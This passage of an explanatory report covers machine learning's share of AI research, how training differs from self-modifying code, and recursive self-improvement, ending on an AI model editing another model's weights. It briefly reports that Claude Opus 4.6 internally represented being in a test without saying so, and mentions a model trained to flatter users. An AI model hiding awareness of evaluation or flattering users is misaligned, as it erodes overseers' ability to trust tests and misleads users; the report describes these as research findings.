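# Machine learning's dominance in AI research, and programs that rewrite their own code

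## Hand-written rules, learned numbers and self-changing code

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Researchers build these systems in two main ways. In symbolic AI, they write explicit rules and logic, and the computer searches over readable symbols. In machine learning, they adjust a system's numbers to fit data or increase reward, instead of writing its behaviour by hand. Most AI research today is machine learning.

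Recursive self-improvement, one of the best-known ideas about the future of AI, fits the symbolic approach more naturally than it fits machine learning. The idea is that an AI improves itself, the improved version is better at making improvements, and the cycle repeats. A modern chatbot's abilities are mostly in learned numbers, and hardly at all in code that a programmer could read and edit, so it doesn't match the common picture of a program that rewrites its own source code. This report covers how much of AI research is machine learning, how learning from data differs from a program rewriting itself, and what recursive self-improvement requires in a trained system. Its examples range from Eurisko, a 1980s program that edited its own rules, to the use of AI in AI research at Anthropic in 2026. Sorting spam from wanted e-mail is enough to introduce the few terms needed.

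### Spam by rule and spam by training

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, runs many tests on each incoming message. Each test that succeeds adds or subtracts points, and the filter flags any message whose total reaches 5.

A person can write a test in three lines, as Kettler shows with a toy example in *Writing and Testing New Rules*, a guide for the filter's users. One line holds a text pattern (the word "test"), another sets its score at 0.1, and the last describes the rule for the filter's report. The pattern also matches "testing" and "attest" unless the rule's writer adds marks that require a word break on either side. Kettler generally advises against single-word tests because they ignore context. A phrase that looks like a sure sign of pornographic spam may also appear in a health newsletter or a note from a doctor.

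Lines like these and the program that applies them are source code, instructions written in a programming language that a computer carries out. Someone who knows the notation can read a bad rule, see why it went wrong and edit it.

Choosing the points is harder than writing the patterns, since there are dozens of tests and they interact. Flach, in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, shows on a tiny example how a computer can choose them. There are two tests and four e-mails. Write x₁ = 1 if the first test succeeds on a message and 0 if it fails, and x₂ likewise for the second. The only spam message has results (1, 1). The three wanted messages have (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The filter computes

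w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and flags the message if the total is above 5. Flach sets w₁ and w₂ at 4, so that the spam scores 8 and the wanted messages score 0, 4 and 4. Other values would do as well, provided that each is below 5 and their sum is above 5.

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are weights. In a neural network, a system of many simple units that multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, the weights determine the network's behavior. Training changes the weights, usually by many small steps that reduce a measured error or raise a reward. Gradient descent, the usual method for real networks, calculates each step from the error. A cruder procedure for Flach's four e-mails would start both weights at 1 and add 1 to each whenever the spam message scores too low. The spam message would score 2, then 4, then 6. Training would stop there, with both weights at 3, because the filter would classify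 all four messages correctly. The filter would then behave differently, although its source code would be the same.

SpamAssassin's default scores come from the same kind of process on a larger scale. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* identifies the method as a perceptron, about the simplest kind of neural network. For version 3.1.0, according to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, around fifteen volunteers supplied roughly a million messages that they had sorted by hand, and software then searched for the scores that classified as many of them correctly as possible. The filter therefore combines tests written by people with scores set by training.

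Both the hand-written rules and the learned numbers can go wrong. Flach once found an important message about a conference in the spam folder. Two tests for long runs of non-vowels had added 2.5 and 3.1 points to its spam score, because the conference's web domain, ecmlpkdd2008.org, has eleven characters in a row that are not vowels.

Developers can also leave more of the work to training. *Spambase* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999) is a collection of 4,601 e-mails published for this purpose. Each e-mail is represented by 57 measurements, most of which give the percentage of its words that match a particular word, and a label of spam or not spam. A model trained on this collection can learn, without anyone writing the rule, that the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 indicate wanted mail, because the wanted messages came from the work and personal e-mail of particular people.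 The pattern probably does not hold for other people's mail, and developers cannot remove it by deleting a line of code. Hopkins and colleagues suggest hiding such words from the model or gathering wanted mail from many more sources, both of which require training again.

A large language model is at the far end. It is a neural network with a very large number of weights, trained on a large amount of text. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes one that the Gmail team trained on phishing, malware and spam. Such a model still needs source code, but the code mostly loads the weights and does arithmetic with them. Much the same code could translate French with different weights. How the system handles an e-mail depends on the weights, which a person can read only as numbers.

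A good fit to the training data doesn't show that a model will work on new messages. Flach compares this to a student who memorises the answers to old exam papers and then fails a new one. To find out whether a new set of weights is better, developers need to check it on messages that weren't used in training. That check is an example of an evaluator, which is anything used to judge whether a change is an improvement. An evaluator may be a test, a benchmark score (the result on a standard set of tasks), a mathematical proof or a person.

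### A base model and its harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox. If a company wants an assistant that manages junk mail, its engineers write ordinary code that fetches a message, puts an instruction in front of it ("decide whether this is spam") and passes the whole text to the model. The model may produce a request to look up the sender in the address book. The code carries out the lookup and passes back the result. This repeats until the model produces a verdict, and the code then moves the message or leaves it where it is.

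The trained language model inside this arrangement is the base model, and its weights stay fixed while the assistant works. The ordinary code around it is the harness: its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" for the same thing, the system that enables a model to act as an agent. An agent is the two together, or in the shorthand that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* records, Agent = Model + Harness. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write this more formally as

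A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g),

where θ stands for the weights of the model and Σ for the harness, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and other control logic g.

The notation is useful because either part can change without the other, and you can't tell from results on a task which one did. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. If the mail assistant catches more spam after an engineer rewrites the prompt, the agent has improved even though the base model is unchanged.

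### Four things that can change

There are, then, several places where somebody could improve a system that handles spam.

Editing hand-written rules is the most direct way to change a program's behavior. A developer adds a line that sends everything from a certain address to the junk folder, and the next message from that address goes there. In a purely rule-based system, this is the only kind of change that matters, because all of the system's competence comes from its rules.

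The harness code around a base model is also source code, but the competence is in the model's weights. An engineer might give the assistant a tool for checking links, or a memory of senders whose messages the user has moved out of the junk folder. The base model then has better information to work with, but its weights don't change.

The company can instead change the weights by training the model further on last month's spam, then put it back into the same harness. *SIA* (2026) describes research on automated self-improvement as split into two largely separate camps, one that rewrites the harness around fixed weights and one that updates the weights inside a fixed harness.

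Finally, the training process consists of the data, the measure of error and the procedure that adjusts the weights. SpamAssassin's developers changed the procedure when they replaced a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects among many candidate sets of scores, with the perceptron, which does the same job much faster. Such a change doesn't affect filters already in use, but it affects every version produced from the next training run onward.

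Changing code and changing learned numbers are easy to confuse when a language model does the work. A model can write source code, including code for its own harness or for training its successor, without changing its own weights. Saying that an AI "changed itself" therefore means little unless the reader knows which part changed.

The source of the change also matters. *Self-Harness* (2026) distinguishes agents that revise their own harness from cases where human engineers or a stronger outside agent revise it. The evaluator can be strong or weak. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as a program that checks formal proofs. They call the rest "judges", for example a language model that grades an answer.

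In SpamAssassin's rescoring, for example, a fitting program proposes new weights. These are evaluated first by a count of correctly sorted messages and then by a vote among the people who work on the filter.

### Self-modification, self-improvement and recursion

Self-modifying code changes its own instructions while it runs. The technique is common and need not involve any intelligence. The core of the Linux operating system, for example, patches its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor. Self-modification also does not necessarily improve the program. Yampolskiy (2015) proposes a classification in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* in which plain self-modification mainly serves to disguise a program. An e-mail virus, for instance, may rewrite its instructions from copy to copy so that they no longer match a scanner's patterns,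 while its behaviour stays the same.

Self-improvement means that a system changes something about itself and then performs better. Suppose the mail assistant retrains its model every night on the messages that its user moved into or out of the junk folder that day, and makes fewer mistakes as a result. That is self-improvement, and it involves no self-modifying code at all, because only the weights change. The change does have to last. If the assistant merely reconsiders a verdict and corrects it, it has finished one task better and is otherwise the same as before. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) draws this boundary for agents that write software: revising an output counts as solving the task, and an update counts towards improvement of the agent only if the agent keeps it and uses it again. (Chen and colleagues use the word more loosely and include better outputs.)

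Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which the improved system, or its successor, is also better at producing the next improvement. Yampolskiy writes that such a system "gets better at getting better". The mail assistant does not meet this condition. After a hundred nights it sorts mail much better, but its improvements come from the training procedure and the user's corrections, and better sorting has improved neither. The hundred-and-first night will probably add less than the first did, since fewer mistakes remain to learn from.

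If the assistant's own verdicts replace the user's corrections as labels for the next round of training, a more accurate assistant supplies more accurate labels, and part of each gain feeds into the next. This is a weak form of recursion. But the assistant's consistent mistakes also enter the training data as if they were true, an example of what Chen and colleagues call a self-confirming loop.

Yampolskiy's example of a self-improvement loop that stops producing gains is an optimising compiler run on its own source code. Such a compiler translates source code into processor instructions and makes the resulting program run faster. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3% (the figures are illustrative), and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The gains stop because the compiler gets faster without acquiring any new optimising techniques. This happens even though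 the loop looks fully recursive, with the program producing a better version of itself.

An AI that gets better at AI research does not necessarily improve at a growing pace. Suppose a new version finds improvements twice as fast as its predecessor, but the remaining improvements are three times as hard to find. The next version will then take 50% longer to arrive. This system meets the definition of recursive self-improvement even though its progress is slowing. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate term for AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary, however. Yampolskiy's requires that returns not diminish, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term to an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

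## How much of AI research is machine learning

Most AI research is machine learning. About 76% of AI papers published in 2024 involve it, according to the data behind Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report's prominent 37% figure is machine learning's share of topic labels rather than of papers, and one paper can have several labels.

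### Labels and papers

Stanford HAI counted 257,890 AI papers in English for 2024, or 40.9% of the computer science publications in its database. A program labeled the papers by topic, and the counts for the ten topics in one of HAI's charts add up to 529,160, or about two labels per paper.

| Topic | Papers with this label | Share of all labels | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 37.0% | 76% |
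| Computer vision | 118,490 | 22.4% | 46% |
| Pattern recognition | 59,050 | 11.2% | 23% |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 10.0% | 21% |
| Generative AI | 34,210 | 6.5% | 13% |
| Knowledge based systems | 20,590 | 3.9% | 8% |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,460 | 3.3% | 7% |
| Multi-agent systems | 13,970 | 2.6% | 5% |
| Logic and reasoning | 11,500 | 2.2% | 4% |
| Robotics | 5,010 | 0.9% | 2% |

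Stanford HAI almost certainly calculated machine learning's 37% by dividing 195,890 by 529,160. Dividing the figures for the other three fields by 529,160 also gives the percentages it published, which are 22.4% for computer vision, 11.2% for pattern recognition and 10% for natural language processing.

Machine learning's share of labels can be much smaller than its share of papers. Suppose a field consists of ten papers, all of which train a neural network to recognise images, and each is labelled "machine learning" and "computer vision". Machine learning then has 10 of the 20 labels, or 50%, although it is in every paper. If the program gave each paper a third label, machine learning's share of labels would drop to 33% without any change in the research.

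Dividing by the total number of papers gives machine learning's share only if the topic chart and the total cover the same papers. In its methods appendix, Stanford HAI describes a single procedure for the whole publication analysis. Its analysts ran one classifier over the computer science publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, to find the AI papers and their topics. Stanford HAI doesn't say outright that both charts use the same set of papers, but it describes no other set. However, the report's counts by type of publication (journals, conferences, books and so on) add up to 263,890, about 2% more than the stated total. Dividing by that sum would put machine learning's share at 74%, so the data don't support a more precise figure than "about three quarters".

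The two labels closest to symbolic AI are far less common. "Logic and reasoning" is on about 4% of papers and "knowledge based systems" on about 8%. Together they cover between about 8% and 12% of papers, depending on how many papers have both labels, which Stanford HAI doesn't report. Some of these papers will also be among the 76%, since a paper about using a language model to fill a knowledge base could easily have both kinds of label.

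About 62,000 papers, the remaining 24%, lack the machine learning label. At most 32,090 papers carry either of the two symbolic AI labels, so at least 29,900 of the 62,000 carry neither. Many of those are probably about vision or language.

### How a paper gets its label

Whether 76% is too high or too low depends on the classifier. Its designers wanted to sort papers by topic, not to separate learned systems from hand-written ones. *The CSO Classifier* (Salatino, Osborne and colleagues, 2021) describes how it compares a paper's title, abstract and keywords with a large hierarchy of computer science topics (Stanford HAI used titles and abstracts). It first looks for topic names in the text, allowing for small differences in spelling, such as a plural or a hyphen.

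It then looks for topics that aren't named in the text, using word embeddings. These are lists of numbers learned from millions of titles and abstracts, in which words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. For example, "Twitter" and "blogs" in an abstract can both point to the topic "social media". This produces far too many candidates, typically more than 70 per paper, so the program multiplies the number of times each topic came up by the number of different phrases that led to it, and keeps the topics with the highest scores.

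The classifier's last step, which matters most for the count, adds the broader topics above each topic it has found. If it finds "neural networks", it also adds "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" and "computer science", as *Ontology Extraction and Usage in the Scholarly Knowledge Domain* (2020) explains. A paper can therefore get the machine learning label without containing the phrase.

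The classifier sometimes assigns a topic that a paper's abstract mentions only in passing. Salatino and colleagues demonstrate it on a paper about identifying people in supposedly anonymous social networks, and one of the topics it returns is "data mining". They consider the topic pertinent, but the abstract mentions data mining only to say that social network operators share data with researchers in that field. Errors of this kind would inflate the count of machine learning papers, because an abstract can mention machine learning as a comparison, a possible application or somebody else's work.

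Vision and language papers can instead lead the classifier to undercount machine learning. Computer vision is the subject of getting computers to interpret images, and machine learning is the method used to build nearly all current vision systems, which are trained neural networks. An author writing for other vision researchers may see no need to mention the method. If the abstract names only the task and the new system, the classifier may assign "computer vision" and miss "machine learning".

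In the published totals, only 62,000 papers lack the machine learning label, so at least 56,490 of the 118,490 vision papers must have it. The totals don't show how many of the rest do. Machine learning's share would therefore be between 76% and 100% if every vision paper counted as machine learning. A careful count by method would probably put the share above 76%, but that is a guess about how authors write abstracts.

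### Which papers count as AI

The total number of AI papers is as uncertain as the label. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses a rule from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes its own AI statistics. The rule counts a paper as AI only if it is tagged "AI" or "machine learning", which excludes vision and speech papers with neither tag. Excluding them lowers the total and raises machine learning's share, again without any difference in the research.

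Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, measured how much such choices matter. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, and they applied four methods to the same 72 million publications from 2010 onwards:

- a search for about 140 English and Chinese keywords;
- subject tags that a program assigns by comparing a paper's text with descriptions of each field;
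- a model trained on the categories that authors choose, and editors check, on the preprint server arXiv;
- clusters of papers that cite one another, which count as AI if most of their members do.

The four methods each found between 1.7 and 2.7 million AI papers, but the sets differed widely. Together they contained 5 million distinct papers, of which only about 595,000 appeared in all four sets.

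Schoeberl and colleagues also tested the methods on 88,305 papers from leading AI conferences. A good method should recognise nearly all of them. The subject tags found 44% and the keywords 50%. The model trained on arXiv categories did best, at 81%, but its training data included many of the same papers. Its definition of AI covers six categories: artificial intelligence, language, vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems and robotics. Papers on logic in computer science were used as examples of non-AI work unless they also belonged to one of the six. An estimate of symbolic AI's share that starts from this model may therefore leave out some symbolic work.

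Sorting papers by venue gives another answer. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted 106,622 papers published at 13 top conferences between 2000 and 2024 into subfields by conference. The three machine learning conferences account for 23,135 papers, or 22%, fewer than the 28,934 from vision conferences. But this method counts a paper that trains a network to recognise faces as machine learning only if it appeared at a machine learning conference. When Li and colleagues mapped the papers by textual similarity, machine learning overlapped considerably with vision and with general AI.

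The figures 22%, 37% and 76% can all be correct, because the first is a share of papers at certain conferences, the second a share of labels, and the third a share of labelled papers. No single percentage is right, because "machine learning" can mean a method, a research community or a topic in a catalogue. Of the three, 76% best approximates the share of researchers who work on systems that learn from data.

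### Conferences, preprints, software and patents

Conference attendance is skewed more heavily toward machine learning than publications are. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had 26,380 attendees in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, while KR, the main conference on knowledge representation and reasoning, had 180. ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, another traditionally symbolic subject, had 270. NeurIPS and the two other big machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, drew 45% of the roughly 101,000 attendees at all the conferences Stanford HAI tracks, and vision and language conferences drew much of the rest.

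The attendance ratio overstates the difference in the amount of research. Symbolic researchers also go to general AI conferences such as AAAI (6,290 attendees) and IJCAI (2,370), and people attend NeurIPS to recruit, to look for jobs or to see what is new. The totals also include online participants, who are hard to count. The numbers do support the claim that few people now attend a conference specifically for symbolic AI.

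The gap is smaller but still wide on arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. *Authors and titles for recent submissions* (2025) lists 702 entries for machine learning in the week to 9 May 2025. The list of the same name for "Logic in Computer Science" has 46 for the week to 2 June, about a fifteenth as many. That week was fairly ordinary, since *Authors and titles for cs.LO in May 2025* (2025) has 174 entries for the whole month in the logic category.

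But the logic category is a poor stand-in for symbolic AI. Much of it concerns the mathematics of programming languages and methods for proving that software is correct. One entry from May 2025 uses fuzzy logic to arrange classroom seating so that students distract each other less. A paper on planning or knowledge representation, which are symbolic AI topics, may well be in arXiv's "Artificial Intelligence" category instead, along with papers on language models.

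Some other measures can't show machine learning's share of AI research because they define AI partly by machine learning. Stanford HAI reports 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its partners identify these projects partly by topic labels such as "deep learning" and partly by whether they use certain software libraries, including the machine learning tools PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. The count could miss a program that plans delivery routes by logical search unless its author had labelled it as AI.

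Patent counts don't help measure machine learning's share either. Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010, but Stanford HAI breaks the total down by country, not by technique. It identifies AI patents by keywords and patent classification codes, so splitting them by technique would raise the same problems of definition.

### From rules to learned networks

By the early 2000s, AI researchers had largely moved from knowledge-based systems to machine learning. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the change for *MIT Technology Review* by counting words in the abstracts of every paper in arXiv's AI section up to November 2018. Among the 100 most frequent words, "logic", "rule" and "constraint" declined the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew the most.

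Knowledge-based systems, which try to put what people know into explicit rules, were popular in the 1980s. Eurisko, another symbolic system, dates from the same decade. According to Hao, knowledge-based systems declined because a useful one needed too many rules. People had to write each rule, which made projects slow and expensive. Machine learning could extract patterns from data instead.

Through the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks competed with other kinds of machine learning, such as Bayesian networks, which represent how probable some facts are given others. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest, by more than 10 percentage points. They used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, and the method spread from vision to the rest of the field. Mentions of reinforcement learning, in which a system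 learns from rewards, rose after October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

Word counts are a crude measure. The AI section of arXiv begins in 1993, decades after the field did, and holds a fraction of each year's work. Hao also did not count arXiv's separate section for machine learning papers, so the shift may have been larger than it appears from the abstracts.

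Hao also reported a forecast that hasn't held up so far. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, pointed out that a different technique had dominated each decade. He expected the same of the 2020s, which meant the era of deep learning might soon end. But publications on generative AI, which is deep learning, were still growing sharply in 2024, and the leading AI models of 2026 are neural networks. The historical pattern is also weaker than it looks, because two of the techniques on Hao's list, Bayesian networks in the 1990s and support vector machines in the 2000s, are forms of machine learning too. Researchers have changed their favourite way of learning from data several times since the 1990s, but they have not gone back to writing most of the rules by hand.

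### Systems that combine both

The counts treat machine learning and symbolic AI as separate topics, but many systems use both. SpamAssassin combines hand-written tests with trained scores, and the classifier behind Stanford HAI's figures combines a readable hierarchy of topics with learned word embeddings. In AlphaGo, neural networks picked out promising moves and estimated who was winning, while an ordinary search program, with the rules of Go in its code, worked through possible continuations. Researchers call the deliberate combination of the two approaches neurosymbolic AI.

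The argument for combining symbolic rules with neural networks starts from the weaknesses of each. Rules are readable and can give guarantees, but people can't write enough of them. A trained network doesn't need hand-written rules, but its answers come with no guarantee, and people can't tell from its weights why it gave them. A combined system could use the network to propose answers and the symbolic part to check them.

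However, somebody still has to express the problem in symbols, and that work overwhelmed the builders of knowledge-based systems in the 1980s. The combination is therefore most attractive in fields that already have an exact notation, above all mathematics.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines machine learning with symbolic methods. A trained neural network proposes proof steps, and a symbolic program checks them. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

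AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics that includes a proof checker. Lean's core is a small set of inference rules, such as the one that allows the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". People wrote these rules, which involve no trained weights. The checker tests whether the rules permit each step of a proof. If one step fails, it rejects the proof, no matter how plausible the rest is.

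Neither Lean nor the network could have done this alone. Lean's rules permit endlessly many steps from any starting point but don't show which ones lead towards the theorem. The network can pick out promising steps, but some of those it proposes are wrong. Lean evaluates its attempts, so a failed one wastes only time. People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and Lean could not have detected a translation that changed the problem.

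Lean checked the proofs here, not changes to the network that generated them. The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, would require a proof before each change to its own code. No checker like Lean exists for most of the tasks researchers train models to do. Nobody can define spam exactly enough to prove in Lean that a filter catches it, so developers have to test the filter on messages that people have sorted.

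## A trained network compared with a program that edits its own instructions

Training a network and running self-modifying code both change numbers in a computer's memory. Two programs small enough to work through by hand show how they differ. The first learns to multiply by 3, and the second adds up a list by rewriting one of its own instructions.

### Learning to multiply by 3

The model is y = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. The one training example has x = 2 and the right answer y = 6, so the weight should be 3. Instead of solving for it, the training program measures the error, works out which way to move w to reduce it, and takes a step.

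The error is the squared difference between the model's output and the right answer, (wx − y)². Its slope, which is how fast the error changes as w increases, is 2x(wx − y). A negative slope means that a larger w would give a smaller error. Gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces the error, by the slope times a step size, here 0.1:

new w = w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y)

| Step | w before | Output (2w) | Squared error | Slope | w after |
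|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 | −0.96 | 2.976 |

Each step removes 80% of the remaining distance to 3, so w gets closer to 3 but never reaches it. This depends on the step size, which a person chose. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first step would take w to 7.2 and the second to −2.88, and every step would leave it further from 3.

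As with the spam filter, no line of the program changed. Only the number stored under the name "w" is different.

### Adding up a list by changing an instruction

Nearly all computers since the late 1940s have been stored-program computers, which keep instructions and data in the same memory, both as numbers. An instruction in an early one might have four digits, the first for the operation and the other three for a memory address. If 5 means "add the number at this address to the running total", then 5100 adds the number in cell 100.

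A programmer wants the total of fifty numbers in cells 100 to 149. Fifty separate add instructions would do it, but memory was scarce. A loop is much shorter:

1. Carry out the instruction in cell 10, which at first is 5100.
2. Fetch the contents of cell 10 as if they were an ordinary number, add 1, and put the result back.
3. If cell 10 now holds 5150, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

On the second pass cell 10 holds 5101, so the machine adds the number in cell 101, and so on down the list. This changes the program itself, so a printout of the memory afterwards would show an instruction, 5150, that the programmer never typed in. The program has to put 5100 back before it can run again.

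In January 1948, IBM demonstrated the SSEC, a machine that could alter its own instructions in this way, although its users rarely needed to. Doing so became less necessary once computers had index registers, which the University of Manchester's machine had by 1949. An index register is a separate counter that the hardware adds to the address, so the loop can go through the list without changing the instruction.

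Programmers also used self-modifying code to avoid repeated tests. On IBM's System/360 computers of the 1960s, a routine for reading a file could begin with an instruction that did nothing. The first time through, the routine opened the file and then overwrote the empty instruction with a jump past the opening code, so later passes didn't have to test whether the file was open. Later operating systems stored running programs in protected memory, which prevented them from using this technique. Modern processors also make it harder, because they keep copies of recent instructions in fast memory and may go on using an old copy after the original has changed.

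The just-in-time compiler is an everyday relative of self-modifying code. A web browser receives a page's code as JavaScript text and at first interprets it, which is slow. When a function runs often, the compiler translates it into processor instructions while the page is still running, and the browser uses those instead. The translation may assume, for example, that the function's inputs will continue to be whole numbers. The compiler adds a check for this, and if the check fails, the browser goes back to the slow version. The page's source code never changes, and the results should stay the same.

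The programmer foresaw all of these changes. The add instruction can only change from 5100 to 5150, and the browser's compiler doesn't get better at compiling over a day of use. The one-weight model doesn't change its own code, but its weight ended up close to a number that nobody had typed in, so it gained a new ability and the small self-editing program did not.

### From one weight to billions

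A language model has the same two parts as y = wx. A minimal program for running one can be a few hundred lines long. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer after layer, picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) and repeats. The weights take up far more space. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion of them, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each.

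Training applies roughly the update rule from the table to all the weights at once. The error now depends on how low a probability the model gave to the token that came next, and each weight has its own slope. Developers use refinements of the rule that adapt the step size, but those are also short, fixed pieces of code.

A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still adapt within a conversation because the earlier text is part of its input. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning that happens when somebody queries the model. An agent can keep what it learns this way if the harness stores it as notes.

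### Why a model can't edit its weights like code

A programmer improves a program by reading it, finding the faulty part and rewriting it. For a language model to do this to itself, it would first need access to its weights, which is the easy part. A harness could include a tool for reading and writing the weights file, and the model could write code to analyse a file too large to read at once.

Working out what the numbers do is much harder. A line of source code usually contains names such as "sender" or "spam_score", and a manual defines each operation. A weight of 0.0173 has no name, and its effect depends on millions of other weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes developers as designing the training process but mostly not understanding the mechanisms it produces.

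Interpretability is the study of those mechanisms. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a passage in which Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a "binary", a program written as numeric instructions for the processor, back into source code that people can read. If researchers could do this for a whole language model, a person or the model could edit the result much as a programmer does.

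Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to understand networks fully, but has now largely turned to other work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team had moved over the previous year towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and there is more immediate work to do, such as finding out why models have misbehaved and monitoring models that increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025).

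Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and they differ for every input. The method helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was probably in a test but didn't say so. This is useful for monitoring, but a description of what a model is computing at one moment doesn't identify which weights to change to make it better at algebra.

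Some researchers think others are too pessimistic about understanding trained networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable as they are. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

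A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It finds that neurons are sparse (each matters on few inputs) and that short descriptions fit them and help predict when they fire. testingthewaters is impressed but points out that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether this holds for models whose designs are secret.

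If Cammarata is right, it would be much easier to find the neuron that responds to mentions of the *Titanic*, and perhaps to remove it. Making a model better at mathematics is different, because the editor has to know what is missing and which changes would supply it. For large models, developers still use training to find those changes.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

The best evidence that a language model can edit weights directly is a month-old paper, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the roughly 800 million weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without gradients or a training loop. Astra could analyse the weights with code and run the model a limited number of times on practice problems. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition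 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Astra had found that the model tended to get stuck in loops, a fault its makers had already warned about. The edit reduced the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing from 93% to 33%. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how the repair works. As a token passes through the network, each layer updates a list of 1,024 numbers by adding to them. When the model is looping, the list shifts in a consistent direction. Astra edited two layers so that their additions shift it in the opposite direction.

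This is real editing of weights, a targeted change based on a diagnosis, so it is wrong to say flatly that AI cannot do such a thing. But the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Takehi and colleagues tried the same on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited Qwen model scored 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode off. That mode is off by default, so a user could have had nearly all of the gain by keeping the default setting.

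Astra also needed about eight hours for the edit. Barry got the same result with linear programming, a long-established method for finding the best numbers under given constraints. That took a couple of runs of about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, since Barry began by studying what Astra had done.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports both a success and a failure among other attempts in the same work. A small network that had to back a car up before jumping a ramp had failed in all 256 trials. After Astra changed 3.5% of its weights in a single edit, the network succeeded in all 1,024 trials. But Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models had been trained to flatter its users.

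Astra did not edit itself in any of these experiments. It repaired or wrote other networks, most of them tiny, and improving Qwen3.5-0.8B does not make Astra a better editor. An AI trying to improve a large model today would have more promising options, such as rewriting the harness code or producing data for another round of training.

### The argument that weights are a program

One could object that the distinction this comparison has drawn between code and weights is only a convention. The fixed program that runs a network does little except carry out what the weights specify, much as a JavaScript interpreter carries out the code on a web page. The browser's code stays the same from page to page, but we still say that a page has its own program. On this view, the weights are the program, the few hundred lines of code around them are an interpreter, and every step of training rewrites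 the program.

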